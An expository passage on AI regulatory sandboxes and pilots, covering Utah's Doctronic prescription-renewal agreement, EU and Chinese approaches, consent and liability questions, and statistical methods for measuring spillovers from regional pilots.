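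Nearly all the agreements so far concern health. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, the first two went to ElizaChat, a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions. Two later pilots, by Doctronic and Legion Health, renew prescriptions, and Legion's covers psychiatric drugs. In September 2026 Nolla Health became the first to let software issue new prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more pilots that had not started by early October: August AI, for prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic-floor physiotherapy. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office also signed contracts that month with two large hospital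 systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back.

### What the Doctronic agreement waives

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. It signed its agreement with Utah in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. The software asks a patient about a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. The list of permitted drugs started with 191 common ones and excludes controlled substances.

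The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains three main waivers. The licensing division will not treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. It relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. It also promises not to discipline the doctor whose name appears on a renewal, if the doctor only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient.

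The last waiver is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians "are untouched". A patient can still sue the doctor, but the state has given up its power to discipline that doctor over these renewals. That power is normally what makes a doctor's signature worth something even when no patient sues.

All other laws still apply, including federal law and privacy law, and an injured person keeps every legal remedy. Before the software discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient that it is AI, explain how Doctronic will use the patient's data, and give a contact for complaints to the state. Doctronic sends the office a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to health that it knows of. It must also submit a final report within 30 days of the pilot's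 end.

Oversight loosens in phases. In the first, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the software sends renewals directly, and the company's doctors check 10 percent of cases afterwards. In the third, they check random samples. The original agreement let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions. The office later required 250 within each group of medicines, which is an improvement because 250 blood-pressure renewals provide very little evidence about how the software handles antidepressants. It also removed the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

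The other pilots have similar steps with different numbers. Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement with clinicians over its first 250 requests and 99 percent over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla's first 100 patients get a prescription only after a doctor approves it. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The software can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and it turns away minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

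### Results so far and the doctors' objections

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged them unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had postponed most of those measurements until later phases.

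Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main figures from the first five months of data, which came out in May. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommendations. When the software declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31 percent of the time.

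These figures are encouraging but weak. The sample was small and the doctors work for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The company seeks a second opinion only after the first doctor hesitates, so second opinions can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Even 97 percent would miss Legion's threshold. The doctors also judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they would not notice a symptom the patient forgot to mention. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could now tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well be right for patients, but the first phase would then have tested a more cautious system than the one that later operates on its own.

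The evidence before launch was even weaker. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2 percent of the time. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

The strongest protest came from the state's own medical board. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and it recommended immediate suspension. Doctronic's proposal had listed the board's chance to learn from the pilot as one of the pilot's advantages. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. It warned that a patient who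 keeps renewing without that check may spend years on the wrong treatment.

The next day, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy declined to suspend the pilot. Their reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. The board's working group on AI was formed after this dispute. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board and warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous" as the pilot advanced through its phases. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards.

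The board is clearly right about procedure, because it could easily have advised on the drug list before launch. Its case on substance is less certain. Many clinicians renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the fair comparison is with a hurried doctor and a long queue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made that comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records. Nobody has published data on whether Doctronic's patients fare better or worse than they would with ordinary renewals.

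A state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the prescription pilot, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A sponsor should not rely heavily on that, since the agency can change its mind.

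Utah has begun to turn the pilots into law, and on 24 November 2026 the office posted draft legislation for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft divides clinical AI into three classes by how much the software may do on its own. Assistive software takes no clinical action until a clinician approves it, directive software acts first under a written protocol, and integrated autonomous software diagnoses or prescribes without meaningful review. Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Doctors had authorised every Doctronic renewal in the results published by then, so there was little evidence yet about directive and integrated autonomous software, the two classes that most need rules.

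### Sandboxes and real-world tests in Europe

The European Union's AI Act waives much less. Article 57 requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox. In 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed amendments that moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Inside a sandbox, a developer and an authority agree on a plan, the authority supervises the work, and the developer receives a report it can use to show that it has complied with the Act. A developer that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for any damage to other people. Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest and they meet strict conditions.

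Article 60 covers testing high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The Act's high-risk category includes software for deciding who gets public benefits. The developer submits a plan to the national authority and registers the test, which may last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The police are partially exempt from the consent rule.

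These protections are good for individuals but poorly suited to a regional pilot. If only residents who consent can take part, the test covers only volunteers, and evaluators lose the main advantage of using a whole region. A sandbox gives the authority more freedom to set the terms of a test, though data protection law and the rest of the Act still apply.

### China's zones and two Western proposals

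Since 1992, Shenzhen's city legislature has been able to write rules for its economic zone that depart from national ones. It used this power in a regulation on the AI industry that took effect in November 2022. The regulation lets companies test a low-risk AI product and put it into trial use if the product has no national or local standard but meets advanced international ones. This helps firms because in most places a missing standard can keep a product off the market for years. It does little for the systems that most need a pilot, because they aren't low-risk.

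China's 2026 programme to start AI ethics review in selected provinces and cities works the other way round. It adds a duty in some places first, without relaxing any rules, so local firms carry the burden of the experiment and residents get the extra protection.

| Legal form | What it relaxes | What it requires | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's negotiated waivers | Enforcement of named state rules | Safeguards, disclosures, reports, audits | Federal law, privacy law, the right to sue |
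| EU sandbox | Fines for firms that follow the plan | Agreed plan, supervision, final report | Liability and nearly all other law |
| EU real-world testing | The need to finish approval before testing | Accepted plan, consent, reversible decisions | Liability and data protection |
| Shenzhen's regulation | The need for a Chinese standard | Low risk and conformity with international standards | Other national and city law |

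Britain and the United States have considered broader powers. The British government consulted in October 2025 on an AI Growth Lab, in which supervised firms could work under temporarily modified rules in fields such as health care and housing. It asked whether one central body or the existing regulators should run the scheme, and proposed that certain protections, such as safety and fundamental rights, could not be modified. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, which the law firm Hooper Lundy summarises as a federal programme of temporary waivers lasting up to ten years. The act could solve the problem that Gerke raised, because it would cover federal rules that Utah cannot waive. But ten years is too long for a test, because it will be very hard to end a waiver that a firm's customers and staff have depended on for a decade. Both schemes were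 still proposals at the end of 2025.

### People who cannot agree

A regulator's permission doesn't mean that the people affected have agreed. A patient can click to accept Doctronic's disclosure, but pilots also affect people who have no chance to agree, such as the patient's children if the drug is wrong, a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi, or a pharmacy that loses business to a service with a waiver. Even a user's consent may mean little, because someone who needs a benefit payment by Friday will accept almost any terms unless a clerk can handle the claim just as quickly.

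In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions for judging such cases, derived from the principles of medical ethics. He argues that introducing a technology is an experiment on the public, even if no one calls it one, because society learns many of the technology's effects only by using it. Medical ethics would require informed consent from every subject, which would let one objector in a city block the experiment for everyone else. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with a group of these conditions, including approval by a democratically legitimate body and a chance for the subjects to influence the experiment.

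Facebook's 2017 news-feed trial is a useful test of the conditions because it was bounded by country and concerned software. In October, the company changed the feed in Sri Lanka, Guatemala, Bolivia, Cambodia, Slovakia and Serbia. It moved unpaid posts from publishers and other organisations to a separate page called Explore, and kept posts from friends in the main feed. Filip Struhárik, a Slovak newspaper editor, calculated that likes, comments and shares on the sixty largest Slovak media pages fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. The Serbian journalist Stevan Dojčinović protested in the *New York Times* that his country's democracy was not Facebook's laboratory. Facebook ended the trial in March 2018, saying that people did not want two feeds. It admitted that the trial had made important information harder to find and that it had communicated the test badly.

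| Van de Poel's condition | Facebook's trial |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Doubtful; surveys or a scattered sample could have shown whether users liked it |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly; Facebook watched users more than the effect on news |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Yes, after more than four months |
| 4. Containment of risks | Partly; six countries, but each in full |
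| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Yes |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Yes |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | No; small independent media had few other ways to reach readers |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Weak |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Only inside the company |
| 10. Subjects informed | No |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No |
| 12. Subjects able to influence the experiment | Only by protesting in public |
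| 13. Subjects able to withdraw | Only by leaving Facebook |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | No |
| 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | No; six countries bore a risk for users everywhere |
| 16. Harm reversible, or compensated | The feed yes, publishers' lost readers no |

The trial does fairly well on the conditions about containing harm and learning, but fails nearly all of those about consent and fairness. So a company can run a competent bounded pilot, stop it when it goes badly, and still wrong the people in it. Facebook singled out six countries with little influence over an American company to learn something for the benefit of the rest, which makes the trial different from the changes it makes to its feed all the time, also without a vote.

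Utah does better in several ways. An elected legislature created the programme, the agreements are public, and patients know that they are dealing with AI and can go to an ordinary doctor instead. Its weak point at launch was the twelfth condition, because even the doctors' own board had no say. The thirteenth condition would be harder for the benefits service in the invented country to meet. Residents can withdraw only if the government keeps a working office with clerks, and that office would have to serve 100,000 people if a tenth of residents withdrew.

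### Who pays for harm

All these legal forms leave an injured person free to sue, but that right is hard to use. A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal has to work out whether the software company, a doctor they never met, or the pharmacist was at fault. Utah's office says it requires participants to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and forbids them to disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. The November draft would go further and make the company liable as a provider. Shenzhen dealt with a similar problem in a separate 2022 regulation on automated vehicles. If a driverless car is at fault in a crash, the owner or manager pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was the cause.

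Europe's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. If the benefits agent wrongly cut off a resident's payments and the resident fell behind on the rent, the law would not compensate them.

A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would suit a pilot better. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988 and pays for it with a small tax on each dose. In the easy region considered earlier, the benefits agent made 16,000 errors a year. If each cost the victim $500 on average, full compensation would come to $8 million, or $8 per resident. The fund would also raise the detection probability d, because people who expect a payment have a reason to report errors they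 would otherwise put up with. Some claims will be false, so an auditor has to check a sample.

Whoever approves a pilot should pay part of the cost of any harm it causes. Utah law exempts the state from liability for losses arising from a participant's actions, and Doctronic promises to cover claims against the state's AI office. The officials who decide how much risk residents should bear therefore lose nothing from their budget if they misjudge it.

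### A community's right to refuse

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let two companies run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department complained that the cars had got in the way of its crews, but the city had no veto. The permit belonged to the state. (The state soon suspended one of the companies.)

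A local vote requires deciding who counts as local. In 2016 the mosquito control authority in the Florida Keys held a non-binding vote on releasing mosquitoes that the British company Oxitec had engineered to reduce the mosquito population. About 58 percent of voters in the county were in favour, but in Key Haven, the suburb chosen for the first trial, about 65 percent were against. The authority dropped Key Haven, and Oxitec released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the Keys in 2021. This compromise was reasonable, but it was possible only because other suitable islands were nearby.

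If regions have a right to refuse a pilot, well-organised and prosperous places will use it most, so pilots may end up where residents are poor or tired of campaigning, and the sites will be less typical of the country. A government could limit these effects by choosing the region by lottery and then asking its elected council to approve, with an independent panel to hear residents who have no vote. The council should be able to demand changes as well as refuse, because most objections will concern the terms of the pilot. If three regions in a row refuse, the government will have learned something important about its service before launching it.

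### Whom sandboxes serve

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, and other critics object that governments are bending public rules to suit the AI industry. Applied to zones and sandboxes, the objection is that the firm proposes the test, chooses the place with the easiest rules, and keeps the data and the product, while residents serve as test subjects and report the problems. Tax zones such as Oman's do not claim to test anything. Utah's programme is more serious, but Doctronic approached the state with its own proposal, and the same office is responsible for both fostering innovation and protecting the public.

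Defenders reply that old rules also hurt residents. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and people who run out of blood-pressure pills are at risk too. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that applicants typically argue that legislators never meant to block this kind of technology. A sandbox can also reveal what firms would otherwise do quietly. People already ask general chatbots about their medicines, without anyone sending monthly reports on that use.

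The replies justify having a sandbox, but they don't show that any given agreement is fair. That depends on details such as whether the state verifies the firm's figures and whether the waiver ends if the service does no good.

Financial sandboxes have a longer record, and the best study of them measures the benefits to firms. Britain's financial regulator admitted firms to its sandbox in batches, which let Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues compare early entrants with later ones in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024). After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The later entrants passed the same selection, so it is fairly unlikely that these gains arose only because the sandbox picked better firms.

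Investors probably valued the regulator's scrutiny and the clearer path to a licence. But funding doesn't measure safety. A lender that overcharges confused customers can raise plenty of money, and an investor who treats admission to a sandbox as approval may fund a product that nobody has yet shown to be safe. Under Utah's law, an agreement is explicitly not an endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention its agreement in advertising without permission. To learn whether sandboxes protect customers, researchers would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of firms inside and outside sandboxes, which the funding study did not attempt.

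## Measuring effects that spill over the boundary

To measure what a pilot has changed, evaluators compare its region with another one, since they can't observe the same region without the service. The natural choice is a neighboring region, which usually has similar industries and people, but the pilot's spillovers are also likely to be largest there.

Suppose the benefits agent, and the businesses that grow up around it, raise economic activity in the pilot region by 4 percent, while an equal-sized neighbour loses 3 percent because some employers and customers have moved across the boundary. The two regions together have gained 0.5 percent, but an evaluator who compares one with the other will report the gap of 7 percentage points as the benefit of the pilot.

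### Direct, spillover and total effects

A pilot's direct effect, D, is the change it causes inside its own area, and its spillover effect, S, is the change it causes outside. The total effect is the average of D and S, weighted by the size of each area. All three effects are measured relative to a country with no pilot anywhere.

Comparing the pilot region with its neighbour gives D − S, which in the example is 4 − (−3) = 7. To find D and S separately, evaluators need a third region far enough away to be unaffected.

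| Comparison | Result | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot region with its neighbour | +7% | D − S |
| Pilot region with a distant region | +4% | D |
| Neighbour with the distant region | −3% | S |
| Pilot region and neighbour together with the distant region | +0.5% | Total effect |

Statisticians call it interference when treating one person or place changes the outcome for another, and most standard methods assume this doesn't happen. Difference-in-differences, for example, compares the change in the pilot area since the launch with the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes differences that existed before the launch, but a loss that the pilot causes in a neighbouring area comes afterwards and still distorts the result.

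Spillovers can also make the comparison understate the benefit. If the neighbour had gained 3 percent, perhaps because its residents found work in the pilot region, the comparison would have shown a benefit of only 1 percent, and the government might have dropped a good service.

### Economic zones in China

Economists who study special economic zones have worked on this problem, because a tax break in one district gives firms elsewhere a reason to move there. Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared Chinese municipalities that got a zone in earlier rounds with those that got one later. Wang found that the zones increased foreign investment, and not merely because firms relocated.

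Wang's later summary, *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (2019), reports that a municipality's own zone raised its foreign investment per person by 112 percent on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33 percent. Wang concludes that the zones created more investment than they diverted. That may be right, but comparing the two percentages doesn't show it, because one zone can draw investment from several neighbours. If four neighbours each started with as much investment as the host and lost 33 percent of it to the host, their combined losses would exceed the host's gain.

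Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) used data on Chinese cities from 1988 to 2010 and found that a national-level zone raised a city's GDP by about 20 percent. They looked for losses in other cities and found none. According to the summary of this work in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019), nearby cities gained from the national-level zones, and the gain grew over the first ten years. Zones set up by provinces had no significant effect.

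Lu and colleagues themselves studied provincial zones in much finer detail. They used censuses of all Chinese manufacturing firms in 2004 and 2008 to locate firms by village, and compared 3,963 villages inside zones founded in 2006 with 55,986 other villages in the same counties. Two years after the zones opened, the zone villages had 58 percent more capital, 35 percent more employment, 49 percent more output and 29 percent more firms than they would otherwise have had. (These are differences in logarithms, which the paper reads as percentages. Converted exactly, the figure for capital is 78 percent.)

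Because the comparison villages were so close, displacement could have produced some of these gains. To test for this, Lu and colleagues first compared villages just outside the zones with villages in counties that had no zone. The nearby villages had about 7 percent more employment and 12 percent more output, so the main comparison had slightly understated the zones' effect. The researchers then dropped all comparison villages within 2 km of a zone village, then within 4 km, and so on out to 20 km, and the estimates barely changed.

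Total output also rose by about 17 percent in counties that got a zone, which suggests that the gains did not come only from firms moving between villages in the same county. Such moves would not have raised the county's total.

None of these tests can detect displacement over long distances. A company that opened a factory in a zone in Hunan instead of in Sichuan counts as a new firm, and new firms, net of closures, accounted for about 80 percent of the extra capital and employment and 90 percent of the extra output. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these firms may be relocations of this kind, which a ring 20 km wide cannot reveal.

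This weakens their estimate that the zones brought net benefits of $15.6 billion in three years. The estimate credits the zones with all the extra profits and wages in their counties and subtracts nothing for losses far away. The only cost it counts is forgone corporate tax, although the zones also offered cheap land.

### Business support in England

An English programme displaced jobs over a short distance. Between 2006 and 2011 the British government spent about £418 million on the Local Enterprise Growth Initiative, which gave businesses in 30 deprived local authorities advice, grants and loans. In *The effects of supporting local business*, Einiö and Overman (2020) divided the land on both sides of each supported area's boundary into rings 1 km wide and tracked employment in each.

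From 2004 to 2009, employment in the first kilometre outside the boundary fell by about 10 percent compared with the second kilometre, while employment in the first kilometre inside rose. An evaluator who compared only streets on either side of the boundary would have found a gap of about 15 percentage points and called the programme a great success. But Einiö and Overman estimated a gain of only 2 percent over the supported areas as a whole, which was not distinguishable from zero.

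Councils good enough to win the money might also have been better at running their economies, so the researchers made use of the programme's eligibility rule. A council could apply only if it ranked among the 50 worst on at least one of eleven measures of deprivation. Councils just above and just below that cutoff should be much alike, and a comparison based on it showed the same pattern, with a divergence at the boundary and no overall gain. By 2012, a year after the programme ended, the gap at the boundary had disappeared.

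The 10 percent estimate comes from only 189 small areas just outside the boundary, so it is not very precise. It may also be too low, since it would miss any jobs the programme drew from farther away.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference comes from what the firms sold. About 80 percent of the English support for businesses went to local services. A column for VoxEU gives the example of a hairdresser who expands and takes customers from nearby salons, because few people travel far for a haircut. Chinese factories sell to the whole country and abroad, so when one grows, the competitors that lose sales may be hundreds of kilometres away. The Chinese studies therefore found little displacement partly because they measured it near the zones.

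The policies also differed. The early Chinese zones offered better roads, utilities and protection of property than firms could find elsewhere, so they led to some investment that would not otherwise have happened. Most English firms already had these things. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, suggests that the English programme may have failed because it was not very selective about which firms it supported and those firms mostly served local customers.

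Wang adds that workers and capital move less easily in China than in rich countries, so zones there have a harder time drawing them away from other places. Still, later Chinese zones displaced more activity than earlier ones, because by then a firm could choose among many similar zones.

These explanations fit most of the other evidence. Einiö and Overman cite a study of British investment grants for manufacturers that found no job losses in neighbouring areas. But they also cite a German programme of investment subsidies that did displace jobs and income.

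An AI pilot could cause both kinds of displacement. If clinics in the pilot region become quicker at routine requests, they may draw patients and nurses from clinics just over the boundary, and evaluators can detect that with rings. But suppose firms in the region use the same technology to process insurance claims for the whole country, and take 4,900 jobs from the other 49 regions. Each loses 100 jobs out of perhaps half a million. No regional comparison would detect so small a loss, so evaluators would report the 4,900 jobs as new.

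### China's AI pilot zones

The cities that China has designated as AI pilot zones since 2019 should be the most relevant precedent. Chinese economists have published many evaluations of them. Nearly all use difference-in-differences to compare pilot cities, or listed companies in them, with others, and they usually measure patents, productivity, and energy use or carbon emissions.

This evidence is weak even for those outcomes. Cities that qualified because of their large AI industry might well have pulled ahead after 2019 without any designation. If a zone attracts engineers from a nearby city, that city is also a poor comparison for it. Patents and productivity measure industrial success. Someone deciding whether to extend an AI service nationwide would need to know how often it harmed people, which these studies generally do not measure.

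### Randomising in two stages

Evaluators can measure spillovers much more reliably if they can plan the pilot before it starts. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out the theory in 2008, mainly for vaccines, which also protect people who have not had them. In the design they analysed, one lottery assigns each area a share of people to treat, such as none, a quarter or a half. A second lottery within each area then picks who is treated.

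Let y₁(p) be the average outcome for treated people in areas where a share p gets the treatment, and y₀(p) the average for untreated people in the same areas. In areas with no treatment at all, the average is y₀(0). The quantities defined above for regions become

D(p) = y₁(p) − y₀(0)

S(p) = y₀(p) − y₀(0)

Total effect = p·D(p) + (1 − p)·S(p).

An ordinary trial compares treated and untreated people in the same place, so it measures only D − S, which Hudgens and Halloran call the "direct effect." Including areas with no treatment makes it possible to estimate D and S separately. This works as long as the effects stay within each area, an assumption known as partial interference.

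The best-known use of the design comes from France. In 2007 the labour ministry began paying private agencies to help graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Each graduate was to meet a dedicated caseworker every week, and an agency received its full fee of up to €2,100 only if the graduate found a lasting job and was still employed six months later. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested the programme in 235 local labour markets, which they sorted into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery decided whether an area would offer help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its eligible graduates, with one area assigned to each level.

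After eight months, graduates offered help by the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than other graduates in the same areas, a gap that would normally be reported as the main result. According to a briefing by J-PAL, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab, those other graduates were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas without the programme. So D − S was 2.5 and S was −2.1, which leaves a direct effect of 0.4 points. About 84 percent of the apparent gain came from the other graduates' losses. After twelve months, the apparent gain had disappeared.

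Only 35 percent of the graduates who received an offer enrolled. The others got no help but faced stronger competition from their counselled peers, which partly explains why the direct effect of an offer was so small.

The loss of 2.1 points is uncertain. It was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that it grew with the share of graduates offered help, as one would expect if graduates were competing for the same jobs. Taken literally, the figures imply that offering help to half the graduates would have lowered employment among all of them by about 0.85 points (0.5 × 2.1 − 0.5 × 0.4), which is a larger loss than career advice is likely to cause.

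Other results make displacement more credible. The losses were larger where jobs were scarce, reaching 7.7 points in the most competitive markets, according to J-PAL. They were also larger for graduates who competed mainly with other graduates. Where graduates competed with a wider group, less-educated job seekers may have borne some of the loss, but the researchers had no data on them. The final 2013 article by Crépon and colleagues concludes that the programme "seems to have had very little net benefits", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

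Earlier studies of job programmes gave mixed results. Crépon and colleagues mention a British programme for unemployed young people that had no significant effect on those outside it, and a Danish trial with hints of substantial harm to untreated job seekers. Neither study used a lottery to decide how many people would be treated in each area, so differences between the areas could have affected the results.

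The two-stage design suits AI services because many of them help people get something scarce, such as a job, a flat or an early appointment. Suppose that patients at a clinic wait an average of ten days for an appointment, and the clinic gives half of them an agent that watches for cancellations. Their wait falls to six days, and everyone else's rises to fourteen. In an ordinary trial, the agent would appear to shorten the wait by eight days, although the clinic sees no more patients than before and the average wait is still ten days. Researchers could detect the mistake by comparing this clinic with one where no patient had the agent.

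The design is also easy to carry out with software, because the operator can switch an agent on for chosen accounts, whereas the French agencies had to find and train caseworkers. Because the share of users varies, evaluators can see whether a benefit shrinks as more people have the service, which gives some warning of what could happen after a national launch.

But the design needs many areas. A region of 1 million people might have 20 benefits offices, which is only four for each of the five shares, and some people would look for work in another office's area. Clinics also have little reason to reorganise around the agent in districts where only a quarter of residents have it. It probably makes sense to vary the share for the first few months and then switch the service on for everyone.

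### When the treatment drifts into the comparison area

Displacement usually makes a pilot look better than it is. If the treatment itself spreads into the comparison area, it hides some of the pilot's effect. A dengue fever trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, shows how analysts can deal with this spread.

Researchers released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them much less likely to transmit dengue and that passes from mothers to offspring. They divided 26 square kilometres of the city into 24 areas and chose 12 by lottery for the releases. The areas had no gaps between them, so mosquitoes could fly across the boundaries and residents could be bitten in an area where they did not live.

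From 2018 to 2020, clinics tested patients who came in with a fever. Dengue caused the fever in 67 of 2,905 patients from the release areas (2.3 percent) and 318 of 3,401 from the other areas (9.4 percent). The trial's main analysis classified patients only by where they lived, and gave an estimate of 77 percent protection.

*Wolbachia* had spread into some of the untreated areas, and many residents of untreated areas spent their days in treated ones. Both would be expected to narrow the measured gap between treated and untreated areas. The researchers had trapped mosquitoes throughout the city and asked patients where they had been in the days before they fell ill, so they could estimate how much of each patient's time was spent among mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*. In a later reanalysis, Suzanne Dufault and colleagues compared patients whose estimated exposure was at least 80 percent with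 those below 20 percent, and the estimated protection rose to about 83 percent.

The second figure is probably closer to the truth, but the first is harder to dispute. The researchers chose where to release mosquitoes by lottery, but they did not randomise who travelled across the city to work, and people who travel may differ in other ways that affect their risk. The two figures are reassuringly close. Reporting both is good practice, and before the trial begins the evaluators should name the one based on the lottery as the main result.

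Exposure is easier to measure for an AI service, because the operator's logs record how much each account was used, though not who was using a borrowed one. If outsiders gain access in large numbers, evaluators need to survey people in the comparison regions about what they use, and promise that nobody will lose access for answering.

### Buffers

Evaluators can keep spillovers out of a comparison by excluding a buffer of land around the pilot area from the analysis. The buffer's width depends on the effect being measured. A kilometre was about enough for the English service jobs, but for an effect on overall employment the buffer should cover the distance that people commute.

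Einiö and Overman explain the drawback of a wide buffer. Nearby places make good comparisons because they resemble the pilot area, while more distant places differ more for reasons unrelated to the pilot. A buffer also excludes the places where people may be losing from the pilot. Evaluators should therefore still collect data inside the buffer and compare it with data from more distant places, as with the neighbour and the distant region in the example above.

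### Synthetic control

If there is only one pilot region, no single distant region may be a close match for it. The synthetic control method, which the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed, uses a weighted mix of untreated places. A computer program picks weights that are zero or more and add up to one, so that the mix follows the pilot region as closely as possible in the years before the launch. After the launch, the estimated effect in each period is

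Effect = Y(pilot) − Σ wⱼYⱼ,

where Yⱼ is the outcome in untreated region j and wⱼ is its weight.

Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied the method to a tobacco control programme that California began after a 1988 referendum. A mix of Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, with a little of Connecticut, closely matched California's cigarette sales before the programme. By 2000, Californians were each buying about 26 fewer packs a year than the mix predicted. The researchers excluded states that started large tobacco programmes or sharply raised cigarette taxes, since those states could no longer serve as untreated comparisons.

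Spillovers can still distort the result. Nevada borders California and had a weight of about 23 percent in California's synthetic control. If Californians drove there to buy cheaper cigarettes, they lowered sales in California and raised them in the comparison. In the invented country, a mix that gave half its weight to the neighbour would show an effect of 4 − 0.5 × (−3) = 5.5 percent, when the true direct effect is 4. It is better to leave the neighbour out of the mix and build a second synthetic control for it. The first control then gives the direct effect, D, and the second gives the spillover, S.

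To judge whether an effect could be due to chance, analysts run a placebo test. They treat each comparison region in turn as if it had hosted the pilot, calculate its "effect" in the same way, and see where the real effect ranks. With 20 comparison regions there are 21 results, so if the pilot's effect is the largest, the p-value (the probability of ranking first by chance) is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, however large the effect.

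That only just meets the usual standard of 0.05, and a buffer can make the standard impossible to reach. If evaluators exclude two of the 20 comparison regions because they border the pilot, the smallest possible p-value becomes 1/19, or about 0.053. The invented country has 49 other regions, so excluding, say, six neighbours would leave 43 and a smallest possible p-value of 1/44, or about 0.023.

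The reasoning is strictly valid only if the pilot region was chosen by lottery, because then any region could have been chosen. If the government chose the region for its good clinics, it may rank first only because of those clinics. This gives the sponsor another reason to choose by lot, besides avoiding site selection bias.

### Effects that reach every region at once

Some effects of AI reach every region. Translators who find their work online, for example, all serve the same market. If a new AI service cuts what customers will pay for a page by 20 percent, the price falls by that much in the pilot region and in every comparison region, so the measured difference between regions is zero. The same holds for other work sold over the internet, such as illustration and programming.

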